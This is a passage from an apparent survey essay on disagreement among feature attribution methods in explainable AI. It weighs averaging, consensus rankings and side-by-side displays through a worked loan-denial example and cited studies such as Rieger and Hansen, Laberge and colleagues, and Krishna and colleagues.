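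Other ways of rescaling can flip a feature's sign. *NormEnsembleXAI* (Hryniewska-Guzik, Sawicki and Biecek, 2024) compares three, two of which subtract the mean or median of the scores and then divide by a measure of spread. Method 1's five scores have a mean of .114. Subtracting it moves loan size from .10 to −.014, so a feature that counted towards the denial now seems to count against it. The paper calculates the mean over many images rather than one case, but any score between zero and the mean still changes sign. The third option only divides by the spread, which keeps every sign.

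Most tests on images use only the ranking of the pixels by score, which centring leaves unchanged because it subtracts the same number from every score. Mahlau and Nolde could therefore recommend a centred scale, which gave the best balance between their two tests. That recommendation doesn't apply to a loan officer's screen, where the sign of a score matters most and centring can change it.

The choice of scale can change which feature ranks first. Suppose one method gives three features the scores .60, .40 and 0, and another gives them .25, .40 and .35. Each method's scores add up to one. The first feature ranks first, with an average of .425 against .40 for the second. If the builder instead divides each method's scores by its largest score, the averages become .81 and .83, and the second feature ranks first.

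Pratama and Tseng had this problem with their credit model. They rescaled SHAP and LIME scores to run from 0 to 1, averaged them, and passed the top four features to a language model that wrote the explanation. The two methods had put mostly the same features in the top ten but in different orders, and Pratama and Tseng concluded that the averaged ranking was "an artefact of the normalisation". They now think it is more defensible to combine the methods' sets of top features and weight each feature equally.

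### How averages perform in tests

Rieger and Hansen tested their average on five image-recognition networks. The average combined the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heatmap from a network's later layers. They cut each image into segments, replaced the highest-scoring segments one by one with uninformative filler, and measured how quickly the network's output fell. Higher scores in the table mean the output fell faster.

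| Network | Average | Best single method |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | 79.9 | 78.7 (Grad-CAM) |
| ResNet101 | 81.1 | 77.8 (Grad-CAM) |
| ResNet50 | 80.9 | 80.9 (guided backpropagation) |
| VGG19 | 86.6 | 86.1 (Grad-CAM) |
| Xception | 76.7 | 75.0 (SmoothGrad) |

The average matched or beat the best single method on every network, which the algebra does not guarantee. The best single method also changed from one network to another. Guided backpropagation was the best on ResNet50 and the worst on Inception, so a builder who chose it after testing one network could have chosen badly for another. On small pictures of handwritten digits, however, the average was only about as good as the best single method. Rieger and Hansen suggest that easier tasks leave less uncertainty to remove.

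Later tests were less favourable. Mahlau and Nolde used 2,000 images from each of two datasets, one of everyday objects and one of traffic signs. On the everyday objects, the average beat all seven methods it combined in the test that inserted pixels in order of score, but some of those methods beat it in the test that deleted pixels. Mahlau and Nolde also built the average one method at a time, starting with the best. Adding the fourth-, fifth- and seventh-best methods lowered the insertion score. They still recommend using every available method, because finding the best subset is tedious and the loss was small.

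Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues averaged 12 methods on a 500-image dataset and scored the result on five criteria. The average did better than the typical method in it on four of them, including faithfulness. It did not do better on the fifth, how far an explanation concentrates on a few pixels, which is unsurprising because an average includes the top features of every method in it. On each criterion, some individual method beat all the ensembles, though not always the same one.

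*Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (Tětková, Dreier and colleagues, 2024) compares 13 methods and their average on 12 measures of quality, using networks that detect damaged barley grains. The average did better than a randomly chosen method on many of the measures, and the team calls it a relatively "safe" choice for people with little time to test. In the overall ranking, however, it came only ninth of 14 for grains with a fungal infection and seventh for grains with missing skin.

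The way Tětková and colleagues built that ranking may have put the average at a disadvantage. They scored each method by taking the reciprocal of its rank on each measure, then the mean of those reciprocals. On two measures, a method that came first on one and last of 14 on the other would get (1 + 1/14)/2 = .54, while one that came third on both would get .33. This favours methods that excel on some measures, whereas an average is attractive mainly because it rarely does very badly on any. Tětková and colleagues also suspect that missing results on some measures lowered the average's position.

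The most direct study of when ensembles help is *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, by Xu, Anguita and colleagues (European Symposium on Artificial Neural Networks, April 2026). They used ten attribution methods to find the 20 most important patches of each image, then combined the methods by simple averaging or by one of four voting rules, such as the Borda count, which awards points by rank. The table gives the results for one network on a test that masks the top patches, where lower scores are better.

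| Combination | Everyday objects | Skin images |
|---|---|---|
| Best single method | .34 | .52 |
| Simple average | .37 | .57 |
| Voting rules, all ten methods | .35 to .39 | .51 to .55 |
| Voting rules, selected methods | .30 to .32 | .48 to .49 |

Simple averaging did worse than the best single method on both datasets. The voting rules reliably beat the best single method only after Xu and colleagues selected which methods to include. The theory behind these rules assumes that a method's ranking becomes exponentially less likely the further it is from a true ranking. Xu and colleagues kept the smallest group of top methods whose rankings fitted this pattern.

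Nobody knows the true ranking, so distances were measured from the combined ranking instead. That makes the check somewhat circular, since a group of methods that were all wrong in the same way could pass it. Some of the gain may also come from dropping weak methods. On a second masking measure, the best single method still beat the selected ensembles for everyday objects.

Another option is to give better methods more weight. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) derives weights that make the combined scores provably more robust and more faithful, and reports that the combined scores consistently beat the individual methods. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) proves that, with the best weights, a combination is no more sensitive to small changes in the input than the least sensitive method in it. This guarantee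 is weak, because giving that method all the weight would satisfy it. Choosing weights also requires a measure of quality, and the common measures of faithfulness can contradict one another.

There is much less evidence for tables of data, like a lender's. Banegas-Luna, Pérez-Sánchez and Martínez-Cortés (2025), in *WISCA*, trained six models on six synthetic datasets with known correct explanations. Their weighted average consistently agreed with the most reliable single method. That would help a builder who doesn't know which method is most reliable, but the average matched that method rather than improving on it.

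### Resistance to manipulated heatmaps

An average may also be harder to manipulate. Someone who knows a network's weights can make changes to an image that are too small to notice and barely affect the network's output, but that make the heatmap look like that of a different image. Rieger and Hansen (2020) carried out this attack on 100 images in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*. They attacked four single methods and an average of three of them: the gradient, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network one layer at a time.

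The attack raised the heatmap's correlation with the attacker's target by .54 for the average and by .74 to .82 for the single methods. Another attack was meant to remove all importance from a square in the middle of the image. The average kept 14% of the original importance there, while the single methods kept between 1% and 6%. The attacker knew which methods were in the average. Rieger and Hansen also found that changes designed to fool one method often fail to fool another. This probably explains why the average changed less, since an attack on it has to fool all three methods at once.

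The average was still far from immune to attack, and the attacker in these tests could change the image but not the network. Rieger and Hansen note that earlier attacks that changed the network's weights worked on every method tested. In lending, the lender has the strongest motive to hide discrimination and also controls the model. Sarpong and Commey describe models that discriminate against real applicants but look harmless under LIME or KernelSHAP, because the models behave differently on the unrealistic inputs that both methods generate. Since the two methods share this weakness, averaging them would offer little protection.

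### Whether there is a true score to estimate

Rieger and Hansen's equation holds for any value of t, so it can't show that a true score exists. They assume there is one and describe the variance between methods as uncertainty about it. But methods with different targets would differ even if each calculated its target perfectly.

For the model that uses x₁ but not its exact copy x₂, the two correct sets of SHAP scores are (1, 0) and (.5, .5), which average (.75, .25). This average has a smaller mean squared error than a randomly chosen set of scores, but a developer might wrongly conclude from it that the model relies a little on x₂, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that x₁ predicts the decision better than x₂.

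A defender of averaging could reply that a mixed answer is good enough for some purposes. If a region of an image scores highly under several definitions of importance, a radiologist probably should look at it, whichever definition she prefers. This seems right, and most of the tests that favour averaging involve roughly this task. The argument is less convincing when someone has to act on the number itself, for example by telling an applicant how much her debts mattered.

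### Whether the errors are independent

Suppose there is a true score, and every method is right on average but has random error of the same variance. If the errors of any two methods have correlation ρ, the error variance of the average of n methods is ρ + (1 − ρ)/n times that of a single method. With five methods and uncorrelated errors, this factor is 1/5, so averaging removes 80% of the variance. With a correlation of 0.8, it is 0.8 + 0.2/5 = 0.84, so averaging removes only 16%.

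| Correlation between errors | Variance removed by 5 methods | By 20 methods | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 95% | 100% |
| .5 | 40% | 47.5% | 50% |
| .8 | 16% | 19% | 20% |

Adding more methods to the average helps very little when their errors are strongly correlated. If all the methods are wrong by the same amount in the same direction, averaging removes none of that error.

Rieger and Hansen's equation holds even when the methods' errors are correlated. It subtracts the variance between methods, which is small when they make similar errors. But close agreement is then weak evidence of accuracy, because methods that share a fault will also agree.

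Measuring the correlation would require knowing the true scores, but there are reasons to expect it to be high within families of methods. Sarpong and Commey list several pairs of methods that coincide under certain conditions. For example, one version of layer-wise relevance propagation gives the same scores as Gradient times Input in a common type of network when it has no bias terms. Guided backpropagation and the similar method deconvolution both fail the test in which the model's weights are randomised, so averaging them would not remove the fault they share. The ten methods that Xu and colleagues combined include both of these, as well as Integrated Gradients and several of its relatives. In an equal average of such a list, a family counts for more if researchers have programmed more variants of it.

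Xu and colleagues report that a lack of independence made no meaningful difference in practice. They tested this by training separate models on separate parts of the data, explaining each one, and comparing the combined explanations with those from models trained on the same data. Using separate data removes the dependence that comes from shared training examples, but not the dependence between two methods that do nearly the same calculation, which is the kind that matters to a lender with one model.

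Averaging therefore seems to face a dilemma. Methods with the same target often do similar calculations, so they share errors and averaging them gains little. Methods different enough to have independent errors are more likely to have different targets, in which case there is no single true score for the average to approach. The equation subtracts the most variance where the methods disagree most, which is also where the assumption of a shared target is most doubtful.

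This dilemma does not apply to sampling error. Five runs of KernelSHAP with the same settings but different random samples estimate the same quantities with independent sampling errors, so averaging them removes about 80% of the sampling variance. But this is equivalent to running KernelSHAP once with five times as many samples, so the builder has still chosen a single method.

### What an average hides in the loan example

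The next table shows the average, range and standard deviation of the five methods' scores in the loan example. The scores are already on one scale.

| Feature | Average | Lowest to highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | .376 | .30 to .45 | .05 |
| Income | −.166 | −.26 to −.10 | .06 |
| Debt ratio | .084 | −.20 to .30 | .21 |
| Loan size | .062 | .02 to .12 | .04 |
| Account age | .006 | −.02 to .04 | .02 |

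An officer who saw only the averages would reasonably treat debt ratio (.084) and loan size (.062) as two minor reasons for the denial. That is fair for loan size, since every method gives it a positive score and three of the five put it at .04 or less. But it is wrong for debt ratio under every method, since all five scores are at least .15 in magnitude, and they split three to two on sign.

The average for debt ratio also depends heavily on which methods the builder includes. Without method 2 it would be .03, and without method 3 it would be .155. Adding two more methods that agreed with method 3 would lower it to .003, and debt would seem not to matter.

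Some ensembles try to correct for this by lowering the scores of features on which the methods disagree. Rieger and Hansen divide each feature's average score by its standard deviation plus a constant. Without the constant, debt ratio would get .084/.21 = .4 and loan size .062/.04 = 1.5, so loan size would rank well ahead. But they set the constant to ten times the typical standard deviation, which is about .77 in the loan example. Debt ratio then gets .085 and loan size .077, which is almost no correction.

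Mahlau and Nolde had slightly more success by subtracting half the standard deviation from the average. This raised the insertion score from .381 to .390 on everyday objects and from .674 to .680 on traffic signs. They designed the rule for heatmaps in which high scores mark the important pixels, and it doesn't work properly with signed scores. Debt ratio would fall to −.02, while income would move from −.17 to −.20, so income would look more important because the methods disagreed about it. A builder could fix this by shrinking every score towards zero, but the officer would still see a small number for debt ratio and couldn't tell whether the methods had found it unimportant or had contradicted each other.

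### Two ways to rescue the average

One reply to these objections is to average only methods that share a target. If several methods explain the same output with the same value function and baseline, and each set of scores adds up to f(x) − f(x′), their average does too, without rescaling. A builder can also average over a choice she can't settle. Expected Gradients, for example, averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines drawn from the training data. The result has a clear meaning because it compares the applicant with the group that supplies the baselines. However, this is the wrong comparison for an officer who wants to know how the applicant differed from approved ones.

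The argument holds under this restriction but loses much of its appeal. People turn to averaging because they don't know which target is right, and the restriction requires them to decide that first.

The other reply is to show the spread next to the average. This works well for loan size, because "about .06, between .02 and .12" describes the methods fairly. For debt ratio, an officer who saw "about .08, between −.20 and .30" would at least know not to base advice on the average. But it looks like a best guess with a margin of error, which suggests that the true score is probably near .08, even though none of the five methods gives a score between −.15 and .22.

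## The case for showing only what the methods agree on

The five methods in the loan example don't support any single score for debt ratio, so the tool could leave the score out. On this view, it should report whatever holds under every reasonable method and leave the rest undecided. The loan officer would learn less than she would from an average, but she could rely on what she learned without knowing which method was right.

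The simplest consensus display compares only signs. *AGREE* (Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2023) describes one that Roy and colleagues built for models that predict software defects. It colours each of the top features from LIME and SHAP green if the two methods give it the same sign, and red if they don't. Applied to all five methods in the loan example, it would colour missed payments, income and loan size green, and debt ratio and account age red. But the colours don't rank the features, so the officer couldn't tell that missed payments mattered most.

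### Partial orders

A partial order is a ranking that can leave some pairs of features undecided. *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) ranks feature A above feature B only if A has the larger score, ignoring sign, in every explanation considered. The explanations came from applying the same attribution method to every model whose error stayed below a chosen limit.

In their opening example, five neural networks learned the function −8 cos(x₁ − x₂) cos(x₁ + x₂) + 1.5x₃ from noisy data. The function treats x₁ and x₂ alike, and the two were equal in the case being explained, so neither should rank above the other. Yet four of the five networks gave x₂ the larger SHAP score, and so did the average (4.65 against 3.90). The fifth network, which had the second-lowest error, reversed the order. The partial order does not rank x₁ and x₂ against each other, but it places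 both above x₃, as all five networks did. It omits a fourth feature, which has no effect on the function, because that feature's score was positive in some networks and negative in others.

The same rule can compare five methods on one model. In the loan example, when features are ranked by the size of their scores, the methods agree on the order of seven of the ten pairs of features.

| Feature | Ranks above | Undecided against |
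|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | All four others | None |
| Debt ratio | Loan size, account age | Income |
| Income | Account age | Debt ratio, loan size |
| Loan size | None | Income, account age |
| Account age | None | Loan size |

Each undecided pair is undecided because one method ranks it differently from the others. Method 4 ranks income above debt ratio and account age above loan size, and method 3 ranks loan size above income.

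The methods agree on debt ratio's rank but disagree on its sign. An officer who saw only the ranking might tell the applicant that debt was a main reason for the denial, even though it counts in her favour under two of the five methods.

Laberge and colleagues avoid this problem by ranking only features that have the same sign in every explanation. In the loan example, this removes debt ratio and account age. Missed payments rank above income and loan size, but those two are not ranked relative to each other.

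The restriction also keeps a consensus display of this kind from contradicting an average of the same explanations. Laberge and colleagues prove that any relation in their partial order also holds when features are ranked by average score or average rank. Without the restriction, the display and the average could conflict. If two more methods gave the same scores as method 3, the average for debt ratio would fall to .003, below account age at .007, although every method gives debt ratio the larger score.

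### Why one dissent is enough

Unanimity can seem too strict. Laberge and colleagues acknowledge that their rule would abstain even if 999 of 1,000 models agreed. If the loan example required only four of the five methods to agree, it would produce a complete ranking by size: missed payments, debt ratio, income, loan size, account age.

Their technical reason for requiring unanimity is that majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three methods rank three features as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two methods put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so no ranking agrees with all three majorities. With five methods and five features, even four-to-one majorities can form a cycle.

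Their other reason is that the one model that disagrees is as acceptable as the rest, so its disagreement casts doubt on the claim. If it were less accurate than the others, a slightly stricter error limit would exclude it. This argument is weaker for attribution methods. A lender can measure a model's error but has no comparable measure for an attribution method, so there is no limit to tighten. A method that disagrees might be poor or might measure something different, and the builder can exclude it only by argument.

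Whether models agree is also a different question from whether methods agree. Laberge and colleagues fitted models to COMPAS risk scores and used them to compare a young Black defendant with an older white defendant who had a lower score. The best-fitting model attributed part of the gap to race. Among models that fitted up to 2% worse, some gave race the opposite sign, so the partial order dropped it, while age remained the most important feature. Dropping race is reasonable caution about what the data show, but a defendant scored by one particular model needs to know whether that model used race, even if another model might not have.

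### Regions where explanations agree

A builder can also try to reduce the disagreement before displaying what is left. In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) divide the input space into regions where different explanations give similar results. They trace disagreement to how explanations treat interactions between features and how they treat features that depend on each other.

Their example is f = 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄, where x₂ is 1 or −1 equally often. One type of explanation averages the effect of x₁ alone over x₂ and gives x₁ a score of zero, because the positive and negative cases cancel. Another type counts the whole interaction and gives x₁ a score of 3x₁x₂. After the data are split on x₂, both types give x₁ a score of 3x₁ where x₂ is 1 and −3x₁ where x₂ is −1. Splitting on x₃ also removes a disagreement about x₄, which depends on x₃.

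GRANITE finds the regions as a decision tree does, by repeatedly choosing the split that most reduces disagreement. Herbinger and colleagues tested it on hourly bicycle rentals, with three types of model and several pairs of explanations. One split left 21–42% of the original disagreement, and three levels of splits, which make at most eight regions, left 2–16%. One useful split separated working days, when rentals peak at rush hour, from other days, when they peak in the afternoon. Herbinger and colleagues note that the approach works best when effects change abruptly like this. Effects that change smoothly may need many regions, which are harder to interpret.

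The explanations agree partly because they now compare an input only with others in the same region. For an input with x₁ = x₂ = 1, interventional SHAP over the whole input space splits the interaction equally, giving each feature 1.5. In the region where x₂ = 1, x₁ gets 3 and x₂ gets 0, because x₂ no longer varies and its influence appears only in the definition of the region.

If a lender's regions separated applicants by debt ratio, every method might give debt a score near zero for a heavily indebted applicant, because everyone in her region is heavily indebted too. An officer who saw only the scores would conclude that debt didn't matter. The display therefore has to show the region as well.

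### Agreement as a measure of quality

Pirie and colleagues' system, AGREE, uses agreement to decide how much weight each method gets in an average. It converts each method's scores to ranks. To weight a method, it finds past cases that the method explains similarly to the current case, then checks whether the other methods also explain those cases similarly. Methods that agree more with the others get more weight. The result is a complete ranking, with nothing left out because the methods disagree, but AGREE relies on the same idea that agreement is a sign of quality.

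They tested the combined rankings by using them to weight features in a simple predictor that bases each prediction on the five most similar cases. For explanations of individual cases, AGREE did better than a plain average of ranks on six of eight datasets, tied on one and did worse on one. But weighting all features equally, without using the explanations, did at least as well as AGREE on six of the eight, so the test is weak evidence that agreement identifies better explanations. For explanations of the whole model, AGREE did not significantly improve on the plain average.

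Two years later, Pirie's *Towards Ensemble Explanation Strategies and Solving the Disagreement Problem in XAI* replaced agreement with robustness as the basis for the weights. Robustness here means how closely changes in a method's scores track changes in the input. Agreement had measured this only indirectly, which limited how well the weights could reflect quality.

### Training a model so that its explanations agree

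Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, change the model instead of the display. Training normally minimises a task loss, which measures prediction error. They minimise

(1 − λ) × task loss + λ × disagreement,

where λ sets how much agreement matters. The disagreement term compares the gradient with Integrated Gradients on each training example, and falls as their scores become more correlated. It uses both the scores and their ranks, because two sets of scores can be almost identical and still rank the features differently.

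With λ = .5, pairwise rank agreement between the two methods on California housing data rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement also rose on new data and between methods not used in training, such as SmoothGrad and LIME (from 56% to 79%). The next table shows how much accuracy fell.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Training for agreement (λ = .5) | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 79.1% | 79.0% | 74.4% |
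| California housing | 84.9% | 83.2% | 81.5% |
| Electricity | 81.3% | 80.1% | 73.3% |

The loss is small in absolute terms, but on the housing data it was about half of the network's advantage over a linear model, which would have been much easier to explain.

Training for agreement might make a network more linear, because the gradient and Integrated Gradients are more alike when the slope is constant. To test this, Schwarzschild and colleagues fitted linear functions to the network's output on random slices of the input space. The fit improved as λ rose, so the networks did become more linear. But linearity alone is not enough to produce agreement, which hardly improved when the researchers made other networks more linear by weight decay, a method that penalises large weights.

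Han and colleagues found that the two methods score the features of even a linear regression differently, so they can also rank them differently. The rankings would usually match if a few weights were much larger than the rest, but Schwarzschild and colleagues don't report whether training produced such weights.

They checked whether the methods had come to agree on meaningless explanations. They doubled the number of features by adding random ones, then counted how often at least one random feature reached a method's top five. Training for agreement reduced this rate from 11.8% to 9.1% for LIME on the electricity data, but raised it from 8.7% to 20.4% for SHAP on the housing data. The rate did not increase systematically across methods and datasets, and all these figures are far below the 98% expected by chance. Still, a lender who planned to use SHAP would want to repeat the check.

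Training a model to increase agreement between attribution methods can help a lender who has not yet chosen a model, but an officer can't use it to decide which explanation of the current model to believe, because it replaces that model with another.

### Agreeing and being wrong

*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) argues that unless the correct ranking is known, a correlation between two methods shows only that they are similar. It cites earlier work in which LIME and SHAP both tended to give the top rank to a word that contributed nothing to the prediction. If both gave the same word the top rank, a consensus display would put it at the top.

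Methods can also agree because they use similar calculations. In one of the researchers' tests on film reviews, Integrated Gradients had a rank correlation of .94 with a version of SHAP that is based on it, but .65 with LIME. The researchers therefore left such related pairs out of their averages.

Methods can also agree because they all correctly identify what a model relies on, even when the model relies on the wrong thing. *AGRI-Fidelity* (Madabushi, Dogan et al., 2026) studies models that detect disease from recordings of poultry. These models can learn to rely on background noise such as ventilation, and different models and methods may then all mark the noise as important. An engineer checking the model would want to know this, but a farmer who took the agreement as evidence about the disease would be misled.

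Madabushi and colleagues propose testing whether the agreement exceeds chance. They mark the parts of a recording that matter most to each of four models, shift each model's marks by a random amount of time, and count how many still coincide. The test accepts agreement on a brief call because it disappears after the shift, but rejects agreement on a constant hum because the marks coincide however far they move.

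A rougher version of this test works for the loan example. Five methods that ranked features randomly and independently would all agree on the order of a given pair one time in 16, which averages to fewer than one of the ten pairs. The five methods agree on seven, so chance probably doesn't explain the agreement. But the calculation assumes independence, and methods with correlated errors can agree far more often than chance would predict without being right.

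Defenders of consensus displays can accept this, since they need agreement only as evidence, not proof. *XALIGN* (2026), which presents a visual tool for comparing explanations, describes agreement across methods as a "practical indicator" of robustness. A result that several techniques share is less likely to be a quirk of one of them. This seems right, but agreement is stronger evidence when the techniques differ more. The tool compares LIME, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree models. KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP both compute Shapley values, so agreement between them mainly shows that KernelSHAP used enough samples.

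### Which methods to include

Adding a method to a consensus display can remove statements but never add any. A builder can therefore make the display fuller by dropping a dissenting method, or hide a feature by adding a method that disagrees about it. In the loan example, dropping method 4 would settle two of the three undecided pairs. Dropping methods 3 and 5 would make debt ratio a unanimous reason for the denial.

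Duplicate methods have no effect when a report shows only the findings that all methods agree on. Five variants of one method count no more than the original, whereas in an average they would outweigh the others. However, a single outlier can remove a finding that every other method supports.

A method that disagrees with the others may still be correct. In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) sort methods into four groups by what they measure, and argue that these differences, rather than differences in quality, cause most of the disagreement. For example, changing the baseline can reverse the sign of debt ratio's score. A display that used only one baseline would show the sign as agreed. Adding the other baseline would change it to undecided, even though both scores are correct and debt's effect on the model is not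 uncertain.

The choice of models matters in the same way. For one test, Laberge and colleagues trained 1,000 decision trees on census data and considered every forest containing at least 798 of them. Any two such forests share at least 596 trees, so much of their agreement comes from the trees they share. Adding a logistic regression to the set would probably have removed many of the statements the models agreed on, given the gap that Thackshanaramana found between tree-based and linear models.

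A builder therefore needs a rule for which methods to include. Sarpong and Commey's principle would admit only methods with the same baseline, value function and other settings, but these would be nearly the same method, so their agreement would mean little. A better rule is to fix the settings that the officer's question determines and vary only the others. If she wants to know how this applicant differed from approved ones, every method should use approved applicants as the baseline, while the value function and the treatment of interactions can vary. Agreement would then show that the varied settings don't affect the answer. This seems to be the most defensible way to display consensus, but the builder must analyse the question first, as proponents of the one-method view recommend.

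### Whether enough is left to act on

Laberge and colleagues compare the number of statements their rule allows with the number a single explanation would provide. For five features, a single explanation gives five signs and ten comparisons. In the loan example, their rule allows three signs and two comparisons, a third of the total. In their census test, the share was .54 when they accepted error rates of up to 17%, about three percentage points above the best model's. Accepting less accurate models can only reduce the share.

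The features that the methods agree on may also be the wrong ones to show. All five methods attribute the denial partly to the size of the loan, so a display limited to agreed features would suggest asking for a smaller loan. It would direct the applicant to this minor factor and leave out debt ratio, which has a larger score under every method.

A defender could reply that giving no advice about debt is better than giving advice that might be wrong. If the display marks debt ratio as undecided rather than leaving it out, the officer also knows what to check, and can rerun the model with a lower debt ratio. This is a good reply when she has the time and means to do that.

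Laberge and colleagues also suggest treating undecided features as equally important and using background knowledge to choose between them. This is less convincing, because undecided features can be far from equal. Method 4 scores income at −.26 and loan size at .02, while method 3 scores them almost equally in magnitude, at −.10 and .12. An officer also can't tell from her knowledge of lending which of the two the model relied on.

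The word "undecided" covers very different situations. The order of loan size and account age is undecided because method 4 reverses the order the other methods give, by a margin of .02. The sign of debt ratio is undecided because its scores range from −.20 to .30. The officer can probably ignore the first conflict but not the second, and she can't tell them apart without seeing the scores.

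## The case for showing each method separately

A side-by-side display shows all five columns of the loan example unchanged. The officer sees that the methods split three to two on the sign of debt ratio's attribution but differ by only a few hundredths on account age, so she can tell the serious conflict from the trivial one. The main argument for this display is that disagreement between methods is information about the model, which averaging removes and a consensus display reduces to the word "undecided".

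### What a merged score loses

For the model that uses x₁ and ignores its exact copy x₂, the interventional value function gives SHAP scores of (1, 0) and the conditional value function gives (.5, .5). An auditor who saw both would learn that the model doesn't use x₂ even though x₂ predicts its output.

The average is (.75, .25). Another model, f = .75x₁ + .25x₂, has the same inputs and feature averages, but its features are independent. Both value functions give it (.75, .25), so its average is the same. Readers who see only the averaged scores therefore can't tell the first model, which ignores x₂, from the second, which relies on it. A consensus display would separate the two models, but it would label x₂ undecided in the first, even though both sets of scores are exact.

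A gap between methods can also show the shape of the model's response. For the curve 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1, the gradient is .034, and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives .993. The scores would be equal on a straight line through the same two endpoints, so the gap shows that the output has levelled off, which a reader couldn't tell from the average of .51 alone.

Herbinger and colleagues trace disagreement to interactions and dependence between features. A developer may well want to know about both, which lends the argument some support. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) lists further uses for disagreement. Some researchers treat it as evidence that a classifier is not robust and start their audit there. The paper also warns that a malicious practitioner can pick whichever explanation makes an unfair decision look reasonable. Showing every method prevents the builder from doing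 this, but the officer still can.

These inferences all depend on knowing what each method computes. A reader who sees .034 and .993 without knowing that one is a slope and the other a total learns nothing about the curve. The gap could also come from the methods' settings, so Sarpong and Commey want analysts to match those settings before drawing conclusions about the model.

### Visagreement and the model's errors

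*Visagreement* (Silva, Guardieiro and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for studying disagreement across a whole dataset. It handles tabular data and models that choose between two classes. The analyst supplies the model and the data, and a software library computes the attributions. The tool then shows a "(dis)agreement space", an interactive view where the analyst can find and examine the predictions on which the methods agree most and least.

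Silva's *Visual Analytics for Guiding Feature Attribution Method Selection* describes three case studies with the tool, using seven datasets in all. The level of disagreement did not correlate with either of two measures of explanation quality, and no feature or group of features consistently caused it. But the model performed significantly worse on the cases where the methods disagreed most than on those where they agreed most. A related study, *Exploring the Relationship Between Feature Attribution Methods and Model Performance* (Silva, Silva and Nonato, 2024), applied nine methods to education data. Silva reports that it found a strong correlation between disagreement and model performance on two datasets.

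This would give a loan officer who sees conflicting columns a reason to doubt the recommendation and look more closely at the application, but she still wouldn't know which column to believe. She also wouldn't need five columns to get the warning, because the tool could measure the disagreement and show a single flag.

Class differences may also explain the correlation between disagreement and model errors. Silva found disproportionately more disagreement on cases in the negative class. If the models also made more errors on that class, the class difference alone could produce the correlation.

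*MOUNTAINEER* (2024), a tool that runs in a programming notebook, groups similar explanations and links them to the data so that an analyst can find the feature values for which methods disagree. Its developers say that one or more methods may be mistaken in these regions. Silva's finding on quality gives that interpretation little support, but it rests on only two metrics, and faithfulness metrics often conflict.

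### XALIGN

*XALIGN* shows TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME side by side for a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Each method gets a heatmap that lists the features down the side and ranges of each feature's values along the bottom. Values in red ranges push the prediction towards the chosen class, and values in blue ranges push it away. Squares on top of the colours show how many of the forest's if-then rules for that class involve the range, and grey bars show how many distinct rules use each feature.

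The colours are averages over all the test cases in a range. An analyst can therefore see that long loans tend to count towards bad credit, but a loan officer can't see how much the length of this applicant's loan counted.

The first case study used the German Credit data and a forest of 200 trees, with bad credit risk as the chosen class. All three methods counted savings below 100 Deutschmarks towards bad credit, and many rules supported this. The methods also broadly agreed that long loans and large loans counted towards bad credit, though KernelSHAP concentrated the effect in a few high ranges and LIME spread it more widely.

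The methods agreed less about age. All three gave the youngest applicants positive scores. TreeSHAP and LIME gave negative scores to several middle and older groups, while KernelSHAP gave those groups scores near zero. The paper concludes that the effect of age is weaker, or more sensitive to the choice of method, than the effects of loan length and size.

KernelSHAP also stayed near zero for applicants with no checking account and for two categories of savings, where the other methods gave negative scores. TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both compute Shapley values for the same forest, so a gap that recurs across unrelated features may well come from their settings, such as the reference data or the number of samples. In that case the heatmaps reflect how the analyst ran KernelSHAP, and an expert who studied the age row for a pattern in the model would be wasting her time.

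The other case study classified 2,148 weather events by whether a weather model and observations both showed ice in the clouds, or only one did. The three attribution methods gave the same general pattern and differed only in intensity, so showing them separately added little beyond reassurance that they agreed.

The discrepancies in the weather study were between the attributions and the rules. An event's minimum height appeared in many rules but had pale colours throughout. The paper explains that a split deep in a tree adds to the rule count even if it affects very few cases, whereas an attribution reflects how far the prediction moves. A large square and its pale background can therefore both be correct because they measure different things, but an expert who hadn't read the explanation could easily take them for a contradiction.

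Two visualisation experts and one expert in meteorological data then tried the tool in individual interviews. All three agreed that they could identify the features behind a prediction and that the display would help them avoid trusting a model too much. Only one agreed with the statement "I understand why the model made this prediction"; the other two were unsure. The meteorological expert, who knew less about explanation methods, found it harder to relate the rules to the attributions.

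Four experts evaluated Visagreement and judged it effective and easy to use, and the evaluation of Mountaineer included interviews with three experts from industry. Such small evaluations can show that specialists like a tool and where they get stuck, but testing whether people make better decisions with it takes a controlled experiment.

### How data scientists choose between conflicting explanations

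Krishna and colleagues studied how people respond to two conflicting attributions shown on a screen. Their online study had 25 participants, of whom 13 were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers and 12 were data scientists or engineers from industry. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, shown as bar charts of all seven features. The researchers chose pairs that disagreed strongly and told participants to assume that the model had correctly predicted a high risk.

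In 68% of answers, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed, and in another 28% they said the explanations mostly agreed. Participants who saw any disagreement then said which explanation they would rely on, or answered "it depends".

Participants had no consensus on most pairs of methods, but they favored some methods much more than others. When two methods disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and Gradient times Input 7.0% of the time. Between the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, everyone chose SmoothGrad or neither. The percentages are not an exact ranking, because a method's rate depends partly on which methods it was compared with.

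The reasons fell into three main groups:

| Reason for the choice | Share |
|---|---|
| The method is better in itself, because of its theory, stability or more recent publication | 33% |
| The explanation fits the participant's intuition | 32% |
| LIME and SHAP are the right methods for tabular data | 23% |

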